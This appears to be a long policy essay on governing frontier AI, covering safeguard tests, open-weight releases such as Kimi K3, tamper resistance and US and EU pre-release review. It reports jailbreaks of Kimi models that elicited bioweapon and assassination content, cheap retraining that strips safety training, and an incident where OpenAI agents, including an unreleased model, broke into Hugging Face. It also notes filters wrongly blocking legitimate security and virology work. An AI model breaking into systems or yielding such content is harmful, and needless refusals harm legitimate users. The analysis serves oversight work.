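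SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers 52 open and closed models from ten major developers, and the share of risky biology requests they refused varied by more than 90 percentage points. Some developers could clearly make their models refuse more of these requests. Refusals are worth having even when users can remove them, because they stop people who act on impulse or don't know where to find a copy of the model that has had them removed.

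A model stripped of its safeguards may still not enable a beginner to make a weapon. Active Site's novices used models without classifiers, and nearly all failed. Guerra calls getting information from a model one small step on a long path, and said in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) in August that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". If so, developers still have time to decide what to do about their next models, but it is too late for those they have already published.

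### A test four days before the files were due

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the British and American testing centres, UK AISI and CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The assessment found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or carry out offensive operations.

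They also found K3 well behind the leading American models:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining full control of a target through known browser flaws | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Steps completed in a simulated attack on a company network | 17 of 32 on average | 28.5 of 32 on average |
| Completed network attacks | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

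The one attack K3 completed would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result is weaker evidence of what K3 could do against a company with a competent security team.

The comparison also makes K3 look safer than it is in one respect. The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. A criminal would have to jailbreak the American models to get help that K3 gives freely, so K3 might well be more useful to them despite its lower scores.

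*Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Moonshot published the weights on schedule, under a restrictive licence. A licence can deter a business that fears a lawsuit, but it is unlikely to deter someone planning a crime. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), far too many for an ordinary home computer. Most people would have to rent hardware or use a hosting company, which could watch for misuse if it chose to. The two institutes had made no recommendation about the release for Moonshot to defy, but they had publicly told it that the model's safeguards let attackers through.

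### Mindgard's warning about Kimi

In the same month, the security company Mindgard got past the safeguards of two Kimi models, K2.6 and K3 Swarm. The models then produced answers about biological weapons and assassinations, including ideas Mindgard hadn't asked for, according to Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations*. Mindgard didn't establish whether any of the information would work. The company sells security for AI systems, so it benefits from attention to such failures.

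Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, told CBS News that jailbreaks are now common and fairly easy. He was more concerned that K2.6 kept producing dangerous material without further prompting. The exercise took a week.

The BBC published the story in September. Moonshot told the BBC that it was carrying out an internal review, was in discussions with Mindgard and welcomed outside testing. But CBS News later reported that Mindgard had alerted Moonshot and not heard back. CBS may have relied on an earlier statement by Mindgard, or the discussions may have been very limited.

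Neither Mint nor CBS News reports any change to the models. The date of Mindgard's warning to Moonshot isn't public. K2.6 was already available to download, but if the warning about K3 Swarm arrived before the end of July, Moonshot could still have held back K3's weights while it investigated.

Moonshot can repair the service it hosts and train its next model to resist the attack. It can also publish a corrected K2.6, but people who want the old behaviour will keep the old files. OpenAI, by contrast, could patch GPT-5 for everyone after UK AISI broke through its safeguards.

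A government order would have the same limit. China's 2023 rules on public generative AI services require providers to correct a model that produces illegal content, so a Chinese regulator could probably make Moonshot fix its chatbot in China. No such order appears in the press accounts. Foreign governments have less power over Moonshot, but they can pressure companies in their own countries that host or distribute its models.

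In *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, Sophie sorts the American government's options for Chinese open-weight models into four classes. Three would apply only if the government first concluded that the models posed an unacceptable risk, for instance after standardised tests. Regulators cannot recall a file from a private computer in another country, so their orders could be most effective before a model is published.

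### Leaving dangerous data out of training

If users can remove a model's refusals, its developer can try to limit how much dangerous knowledge the model contains. The usual method is to filter the most dangerous material out of the training data.

The results for language models are encouraging. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), models trained on filtered text withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile retraining, where each step slightly adjusts the weights. But filtering can't stop a user from supplying the missing information, and a model that reasons well may be able to use it.

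Filtering was much less effective in a model of genomes. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on genetic sequences, had left viruses that infect people out of its training data. Researchers from Scale AI, Princeton, SecureBio and other institutions used a set of tests called BioRiskEval to measure how well this filtering held up. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, reports that 50 steps of retraining, which took less than an hour on one high-end chip, restored the model's ability to predict the missing kind of sequence.

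Evo 2 had some of this knowledge even without retraining. The researchers found signals inside it that predicted the effects of viral mutations about as well as another model trained on unfiltered data.

The two results probably differ because viruses are related to one another, so the sequences that remain in the training data carry information about those that are missing. A laboratory protocol is harder to work out from other protocols. This explanation is uncertain because the two projects tested different models in different ways.

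Evo 2's recovered abilities were also weak. Its predictions of how mutations affect a virus correlated at only about 0.2 with the measured effects, where 1 would be perfect. Wei and colleagues consider this far too low for reliable misuse. They had data on disease severity only for influenza A. So BioRiskEval shows that the filter failed, but not that Evo 2 was dangerous. A later model might predict much better, and its developer could no longer assume that filtering had made it safe to publish.

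### Training that resists tampering

Another approach is to train the model so that hostile retraining doesn't work, or takes much longer. Researchers usually measure this by the number of retraining steps a safeguard survives. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* reports that ordinary refusal training fails within a few steps, while one method designed to resist tampering lasts for hundreds. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives a similar figure of several hundred steps for the best methods that try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge.

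Even 10,000 steps would be fairly cheap to run. BioRiskEval's 50 steps took less than an hour on one chip. At that rate, 10,000 would take at most 200 hours, and renting the chip at an assumed $3 an hour would cost at most $600. This estimate is rough because model size and step length vary, and *Deep Ignorance* doesn't show that its models would have failed soon after 10,000 steps. But a small criminal group could afford even ten times $600.

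Besides money, an attacker needs suitable data and the engineering skill to use it. The skill may soon matter less. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* points out that AI agents can increasingly help with the engineering, which would leave cost as the main obstacle.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a newer method for genome models that alters the weights so that standard retraining recovers less of the restricted knowledge. The altered model initially works as before. The method deserves testing by people who want to break it. Guerra says it's unclear whether developers will ever achieve real tamper resistance, and notes that closed models can be tampered with too.

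### Testing the model an attacker will have

Because both remedies are partial, the assessment before publication matters more than it does for a closed model. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra with and without its safeguards, because customers would get the version with them. The assessment of an open-weight model has to focus mainly on the version without safeguards, since somebody will probably remove them.

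Testing a model with its refusals removed may still understate the danger, because an attacker can also add knowledge. The *Singapore Consensus* therefore says a worst-case assessment must examine what the model could do after malicious retraining. OpenAI did some of this assessment before it released gpt-oss.

Few developers follow suitable evaluation procedures. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four evaluation practices and checked 37 families of open-weight models from 2025 and early 2026 against them. One family met all four, and most met none. Paskov and colleagues wrote the standard themselves, and developers may have run tests they didn't publish, but these factors are unlikely to explain most of the gap.

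Better tests won't help much if nobody has to act on the results. UK AISI and the US telecommunications agency NTIA have recognised that restricting an open release is one of the strongest safeguards. But as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* points out, there is no clear mechanism for turning a worrying result into a restriction. For example, two governments' testers published their results on Kimi K3 while its files were still private, and the release went ahead.

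### The case for openness

Outsiders can study an open-weight model without asking its developer. They can choose their own tests, look inside the model, repeat one another's experiments and publish the results without showing the company a draft. By contrast, Relman couldn't name the chatbot he had tested, and SecureBio depends on OpenAI for access. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) concludes that closed models are generally unsuitable for research that evaluates models, compares them or explains how they work. Running a large open model takes money and expertise, but hosting companies can make it cheaper.

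Defenders sometimes need these models too. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate because the safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable misclassified its analysis as an attack. The virologist in Taiwan whom OpenAI's filters had frustrated could also work with an open model, without needing an institution to apply or a company to give permission.

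In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter urging policymakers not to ban open weights. They acknowledged risks but argued that openness strengthens defence and helps people find and fix flaws. Anthropic's Dario Amodei replied that the opposite seemed at least as likely, CBS News reports. Both sides have commercial interests, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and NVIDIA sells the chips that run open ones.

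The *International AI Safety Report 2026* partly supports Amodei, warning that attackers may use open models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. Defenders can use open models the same way, but finding a weakness helps them only if someone can install a fix, which the developer of a closed model can do for all users.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting downloads misses the real weakness: retraining can undo safety training in any model. It cites an experiment in which researchers compromised a closed OpenAI model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, through the company's own retraining service for less than 20 cents. This is a good reason to guard such services but a weaker one to publish weights, because OpenAI can inspect the training data, close the account or shut down the service.

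Restrictions by one country would also do less than their supporters hope, and some critics fear they would push users towards Chinese models. RAND (2026) lists nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks, including safeguards for open models and screening of customers who buy biological materials, and warns that several would be ineffective if the United States acted alone. Measures outside the model matter more for open-weight models, because a DNA supplier can refuse a suspicious order whichever model helped to write it.

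In 2024, the NTIA concluded that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor and respond to the risks as models improved. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* argues for clear thresholds that a model must meet before open release, partly because a single disaster could turn the public against openness altogether. Someone who values open models could support such thresholds for that reason alone.

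People who agree about the danger may still disagree about where to set the threshold. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* considers models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Its author guesses that releasing them openly would cause perhaps 100,000 expected deaths a year, but thinks it would reduce larger later risks, especially the loss of human control over AI, by enough to outweigh those deaths. The author still wouldn't actively campaign for such a release, because the deaths would be a great harm and the benefits are uncertain. A developer that accepted this argument and published the weights would be deciding for everyone, and couldn't reverse the decision if the guess was wrong.

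## Federal review of models before release in the United States

A government has the most influence over a model before its release, and may have almost none afterwards if the weights are open. On 2 June 2026, ten days before the shutdown of Claude Fable 5, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show their most capable models to the government before releasing them. Developers may decline, and the order gives officials no new power to stop a model that does badly in testing.

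### The order of 2 June

Trump had planned to sign a broader version of the executive order on 21 May but put it off, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. The delay reportedly followed calls from David Sacks, his former AI czar, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days with each model, and the final order gives it 30. The law firm A&O Shearman describes the cut as a compromise between officials concerned with national security and those opposed to regulation.

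In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) 60 days to develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cybersecurity. They also had to set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model has crossed it.

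A developer can ask whether a model it is still building would be covered. If it would be, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order sets no waiting period between this limited release and the public one.

The order covers models based only on their cyber ability, so a model that could guide a novice through making a biological virus but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside it. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, also tests for biological and chemical weapons risks under voluntary agreements with developers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) traces this testing to the Biden administration, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI signed new agreements with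 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. But the order doesn't mention CAISI, and it gives only a consulting role to NIST, the standards agency that CAISI is part of.

The order also attaches no consequence to a bad result. Officials may share their assessment with the developer "as appropriate", but the section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance for a release. This limits only what officials can do under that section, so it is narrower than the bar on mandatory licensing that a White House official later described to Axios. Another clause preserves every department's existing legal powers, and the Commerce Department used one of them, export control, against Anthropic ten days later.

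A bad result may therefore have consequences for a developer that volunteers a model. Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the arrangement "voluntary in form" and points to the substantial system behind it, including the NSA's classified tests. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a company that thought the NSA had misjudged its model would need to find another law to sue under.

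### How the government held back GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was the first model to go through anything like this review, in late June, before the agencies had finished designing the process. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to offer the model at first only to a few partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

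OpenAI agreed, and the limited release began on 26 June. Quartz (2026) reported that it would start with 20 partners and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff the government was approving access customer by customer. According to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, OpenAI's executives said they sent the government a list and got feedback on it, but they couldn't share details of how the White House made its choices. A company that OpenAI trusted but the government turned down would have had no published criteria to use in challenging the decision.

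There is little public evidence for the request. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate. Nobody has reported that a tester broke those safeguards. The government acted on Fable after a reported jailbreak, but GPT-5.6's capability alone seems to have been enough to prompt this request.

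OpenAI's own results partly support the comparison with Mythos. OpenAI reported in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that Sol, the strongest of the three GPT‑5.6 models, was competitive with Claude Mythos Preview on one test of writing exploits while producing about a third as much text. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that Sol was below the Critical level in cybersecurity.

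OpenAI also said it had spent more than 700,000 hours of computing, measured on a standard AI chip, on automated attempts to find universal jailbreaks, equivalent to running one chip for about 80 years. This figure shows how extensively OpenAI searched, but not how well the safeguards held.

Altman wrote on X that he thought thorough safety tests were reasonable but that he disliked the government "picking the customers", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6*. OpenAI argued that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those defending computer systems. The company said it had accepted the limits because it thought they were the best way to reach a wide release within weeks.

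CAISI did more testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, OpenAI announced that it would release the models to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the limited release began. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light".

A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". Yet a source had told Axios in June that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had "tested and approved" the model. The official was probably right about the law, since OpenAI could have launched without waiting. But Lutnick's department had taken a competitor's main product off the market less than two weeks before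 he discussed GPT-5.6 with Altman, and few companies would have treated a request from the department as optional.

The denial also implies that nobody could have refused OpenAI permission, so the company would have had no decision to appeal.

It isn't clear how much of the testing concerned biology. CAISI may have looked at the weak biological refusals that SecureBio found in Sol after the limited release, but the public has no way to know. Officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* adds that the pause was to last while the administration implemented the executive order. The pause evidently had exceptions or ended early, because CAISI and its British counterpart published findings on the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July.

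### The unpublished framework

On 3 August, the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. It would not release the text or say when companies would start using it. The order classifies the cyber tests but not the framework, so many people had expected to read it. An official told Axios that the administration wouldn't necessarily "broadcast" something just because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

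Officials went through the framework with companies at the White House the next day. The AI Now Institute, which criticises the secrecy, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among those taking part. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. What outsiders know of the contents comes mostly from unnamed people who spoke to Nolan or to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026):

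| Question | Order of 2 June | August framework, as sources described it |
|---|---|---|
| Which models are covered? | Those above a classified threshold of cyber ability | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, with neither term clearly defined |
| Who reviews them? | The NSA's director decides which models are covered | Officials from several offices |
| When do companies submit them? | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | As close to launch as possible, for a review of up to 30 days |
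| Who may use a model during review? | Left to the framework | Few of the developer's own staff, in a high-security environment with detailed logs |
| Who gets early access afterwards? | Partners the developer and government choose together | Unclear, including whether foreign governments qualify |

Testing a model just before launch makes the results more accurate, because less will change afterwards, but it leaves less time to fix problems. If reviewers reported problems early in a 30-day review, the developer could have as much time to fix them as OpenAI had after SecureBio's early findings on GPT-6.2 Astra. However, the developer's engineers would need access to the model during the review, which the framework reportedly limits.

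Those limits do serve a good purpose, because a company can use a powerful model internally for months before anyone outside knows it exists. An unreleased OpenAI model took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Nolan notes that earlier proposals for governing AI often missed internal use. But a company that wanted to avoid the limits could submit its model later, or not at all.

Excluding open-weight models is harder to defend, because they are the models the government can do least about after release. Nolan points out that they include the Chinese models Washington worries about most, from companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Those companies were unlikely to join a voluntary American review anyway. American developers of open models are divided about the exclusion. Some could benefit from having fewer obligations, while others fear that customers will prefer closed models with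 apparent government approval.

Little is public about how the framework has worked since. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the text was still secret, and that Altman said OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra. If the framework covers any model, it very likely covers Astra, which is rated Critical in cybersecurity. The government doesn't have to publish its results, and outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers were satisfied, whether they found a problem, or whether OpenAI fixed one.

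The pledge on outside auditors was part of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September. The accord also calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, and an independent committee of the board to make sure problems get fixed. The company's own board would make the final decision on an auditor's finding. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reported that the accord creates no new legal requirements and that Trump called it morally binding.

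### The senators' letter

On 3 August, the day the White House announced the framework, five Democratic senators called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" in a letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026). Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly accepted that the government might have had real security concerns about Fable and GPT-5.6, but complained that companies and customers couldn't predict when it would act, on what evidence or under which law.

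The senators also argued that this uncertainty helps China, since a hospital or an allied government that might lose an American model overnight has a reason to build its systems on a Chinese one. They pointed out that one Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the order against Anthropic, but that is weak evidence because share prices move for many reasons. Their other example, Hugging Face's use of a Chinese model to investigate the break-in, is better. However, Hugging Face used that model because of the American companies' filters, and the senators could only suggest that fear of the government might make those filters even stricter.

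The letter contains nine questions. Several ask for exactly what was missing in June:

- What public standards decide whether a model is dangerous enough to restrict?
- How will officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak, a flaw the developer can repair and a capability that is itself an unacceptable risk?
- Can independent experts take part in the testing, and under what legal authority?
- Will a company get notice, a chance to present technical evidence, a deadline for the decision and an appeal?
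- When officials informally ask for changes to a model, what law are they relying on, and what record do they keep?

The last question applies especially to GPT-5.6, because the government restricted that model by request. The senators wanted answers within 30 days. In the longer run they wanted a law, which they argued was necessary for a rigorous and predictable process.

The administration doesn't appear to have answered publicly, but it may have replied privately, since the senators had allowed for a classified annex. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that in early October two Democratic senators were still asking about the industry's influence on the framework, which remained unpublished. Two days after the letter, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about federal oversight of models that companies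 have not yet released (Senator Banks's office, *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026).

### Proposals to make outside judgement binding

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law for frontier developers. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block a training run it considered too risky. A company that had built a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

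Under this plan, outsiders would test models and the government would decide what to block. Blocking a training run, long before release, would prevent a dangerous model from existing, so nobody could steal it or misuse it inside the company. But officials would have to judge the model before anyone could test it, using forecasts and results from its predecessors, and the developer would find it just as hard to prove them wrong.

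The ability to appeal would therefore matter a great deal. Anthropic had asked in June for a fair process set out in law, and the senators' letter suggests what such a process would need. Appeals would also have to be quick, because a year-long appeal would do little for a company whose model will be out of date in six months.

Twenty-two scientists made a related proposal in a September 2026 University of Cambridge paper, calling for auditors inside AI companies. An auditor who works there every day could see a weak safeguard months before launch, and could also see what staff do with a model that is never released to the public. But access alone wouldn't let an auditor stop a release. A law would also have to require the company to wait after a serious finding, or require the auditor to report the finding to a regulator who could block the launch. In the second case, the company could appeal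 to the regulator or a court, and the auditor wouldn't have to argue with the managers who control access to the building.

Raj Panjabi, a physician who directed biodefence at the White House under President Biden, has called for triggers, which are findings that lead to a particular response everyone accepted before knowing whose model it would affect. For example, a company and a regulator might agree that the company will delay any release if two independent testers can make the model give practical help with a listed pathogen. If testers then report such a result, the company can still argue that they made a mistake, and a third tester can repeat the work. But the company can no longer argue that the finding isn't serious enough to matter, an argument it would be most tempted to make shortly before launch.

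A trigger would restrain officials too, much as an agreed severity scale might have in the dispute over Fable. The list of triggers would be hard to write, because testers keep discovering new kinds of danger and a model could be dangerous in a way that matches none of the triggers. An emergency power could cover those cases, but officials would need to use it rarely, or companies would have to guess again.

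### The objections

Sacks, who still advises Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", in which an industry's leading firms use regulation for their own benefit. The worry is reasonable because Anthropic can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a new competitor can, and its chief executive would be helping to write the rules. A law could reduce the problem by covering only the most capable models, since few small companies make them.

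The objection about capture applies at least as strongly to the present arrangement. Three leading companies commented on the framework in private, and companies that weren't invited to the meeting don't know what the framework contains. In Nolan's article, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Someone who fears capture should at least want the rules published so that the companies left out can read them and object.

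Critics also fear that reviews would make the United States lose its lead over China. How far a review sets a company back depends on what the company can do while it waits. If a company finishes a new model every four months, and each has a 30-day review before release while engineers carry on with the next, customers get every model 30 days late, but the delay doesn't grow. Amodei's wait before using a much stronger model to build its successor would delay the successor's development as well. After five such waits of 60 days, the company could be as much as 300 days behind if it found nothing useful to do in the meantime.

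The objection is weak against a short review but stronger against the longer wait. The review delayed GPT-5.6 by 13 days, and in the July tests Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models in cyberattacks. People who support the longer wait have to believe that the danger of AI speeding up its own development justifies giving up some of that lead, or that China would agree to something similar.

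There may also be too few qualified testers. The same small group of organisations already carries out most outside assessments. But there are few models to test. If six companies each submitted four models a year, and each review took 30 days, about two models would be under review at any time. A well-funded centre could manage that if it could pay enough to keep staff whom the companies would like to hire. Testing every minor update as well would be much harder.

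Political misuse seems to me the most serious of the four objections.

A government that can block a release can use that power to punish a company it dislikes or favour one that has pleased it. In late June, Reuters described Anthropic as being in a legal and regulatory battle with the government. Nothing public shows that the dispute influenced the order against Fable, but the evidence is secret, so outsiders cannot rule it out.

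Written criteria, published reasons and a quick appeal would make such abuse harder. Moving the decision away from the security agencies would also help. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, told Nolan that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". These measures would not stop a determined president, who could appoint the agency's head. But any president can already pressure companies informally, and a company finds it harder to challenge a request than a written order.

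### Bills in Congress

Trahan co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would put oversight of frontier AI under a civilian-led federal framework. In the Senate, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, have proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would create a programme in the Department of Energy to evaluate advanced AI and inform federal oversight. The department is a plausible choice because its laboratories look after the country's nuclear weapons and already employ people with security clearances. Hawley called the bill "pretty modest" in Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026).

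The Senate was also working on a broader framework in September. In a letter published by the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition asked senators to let the government set binding safety standards and to require independent audits. It also asked them not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones. The signatories ranged from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, and included FAR.AI, which tests models and could gain work from mandatory audits.

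The president is an obstacle to any such law. The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton* reports that he has rejected calls for new regulation and prefers voluntary audits. In early October, he gave a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, 120 days to report on the risks of AI and the federal government's responsibilities. Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, have urged Clayton to take a comprehensive approach, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*.

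Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the Hawley–Blumenthal bill has become law. If Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The task force is due to report about a month after that term ends.

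## The European Union's rules on accepting risk

In the European Union, developers of the most capable models have a legal duty to assess and reduce the risks, whereas in the United States a company can decline the government's review of its new model. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that don't meet this duty. But developers don't need a licence from the Union to release a model. The developer decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it writes itself, and officials mostly judge that decision afterwards.

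### Which models the law covers

The duties come from the AI Act, a 2024 law that also applies to foreign companies offering models in the Union. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those with "systemic risk", which roughly means models capable enough to do large-scale harm to public health, safety or society. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the law presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A chip performing a million billion operations a second would need more than 300 years to do this. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts.

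A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, which may be long before launch. The developer can argue that the model isn't among the most capable despite passing the threshold, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. Publishing the weights doesn't exempt a model with systemic risk. Offering the weights for download counts as putting the model on the market, so a Chinese developer of an open-weight model above the threshold has the same duties as OpenAI.

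The developer has four main duties: to evaluate the model, including by attacking it; to assess and reduce the systemic risks; to report serious incidents; and to protect the model against theft. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but developers of models on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The Act doesn't specify most of the method. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set out a detailed procedure in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The Commission appointed them as independent experts to lead the drafting, and published the final text on 10 July 2025. The Code is voluntary, and following it isn't conclusive evidence that a company has obeyed the law.

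In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts said they had written the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to keep the rules focused on the most advanced models.

### The developer's test of acceptable risk

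A company that signs the Code first writes a safety framework (Measure 1.1). For each systemic risk, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier its model hasn't reached (Measure 4.1), and describe the safeguards it would need at each tier. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its Preparedness Framework didn't describe the safeguards it would need at the Critical level.

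Companies must address four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, loss of human control over a model, and harmful manipulation. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so the company needs to define one in the framework it sends to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

The Code doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. Companies must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they may use words such as "moderate" instead of numbers (Measure 3.4). Hanna and Joseph disagreed about a one in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe. If one company adopted Hanna's view and another adopted Joseph's, both companies' frameworks might comply, as long as each company could justify its criteria.

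The Code's requirement to justify accepting a risk puts the burden of proof on the company, so critics such as David Relman don't have to show that the risk is unacceptable. The preamble also invokes the precautionary principle for risks that scientists can't yet assess fully.

The company then judges the model against its criteria with a safety margin. The margin has to allow for the possibility that tests missed some of the model's abilities, that the model will later improve, or that people will get around its safeguards. Suppose a framework requires safeguards to stop at least 95% of expert attacks, and a model's safeguards stop 96% in tests. If the test result could be off by three percentage points, the true figure might be 93%, and the model shouldn't pass. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but doesn't specify its size, so a company that wants to launch has some room to choose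 one that lets its model pass.

Under Measure 4.2, the company may develop, use or sell a model only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable". The company itself makes that determination. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the model again, and hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary.

Finally, the company sends the AI Office a Model Report. The report contains a detailed justification for accepting the risk, the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and an account of how the company made the decision (Measure 7.2). It also includes all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test (Measure 7.3). The company can redact information only on the basis of national security laws.

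The company must give the AI Office this report by the time the model goes on the market (Measure 7.7). The office may accept the full report up to 15 business days late if it considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company sends its justification without delay. Officials may therefore have no time to read the justification before the public can use the model. The public gets at most a summary, and only "insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risk (Measure 10.2).

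### When outsiders must test a model

OpenAI's framework lets the company decide whether a release warrants outside testing. Appendix 3.5 of the Code makes outside testing the default for every model with systemic risk, as part of the full assessment before release. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and adequate information security, and they must agree to protect commercial secrets.

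These testers must also have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer and be free to reach their own conclusions. It isn't clear how much paid work would make a tester financially dependent. SecureBio, which asks some companies to cover its costs, would probably qualify if no single company provided much of its income.

Evaluators are entitled to adequate access, information, time and computing power. Where appropriate, they should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, its written reasoning and some of its internal workings (Appendix 3.4). The Code would give SecureBio a much stronger case for the kind of access that revealed the weak refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra.

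The Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most tests. SecureBio delivered its final report on GPT-6.2 Astra 15 business days after receiving the model, and had only a week for GPT-5.5. These shorter periods wouldn't necessarily breach the Code, because the 20 days are an example and include time to design new tests, while SecureBio mostly reused its own. A week still looks short for judging whether a determined attacker could get past the safeguards.

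A company can skip outside testing in two situations, one of which is when it can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call that stays open for 20 business days. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk, and explain the failed search to the AI Office. A company that offered evaluators poor terms might easily fail to find one and so avoid outside testing.

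The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already accepted. The developer must not foresee the new model causing harm in a materially different way, and the model must score no higher on relevant tests, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. There must also be no known difference, including in the safeguards, that could foreseeably make the new model materially more dangerous (Appendix 2.2).

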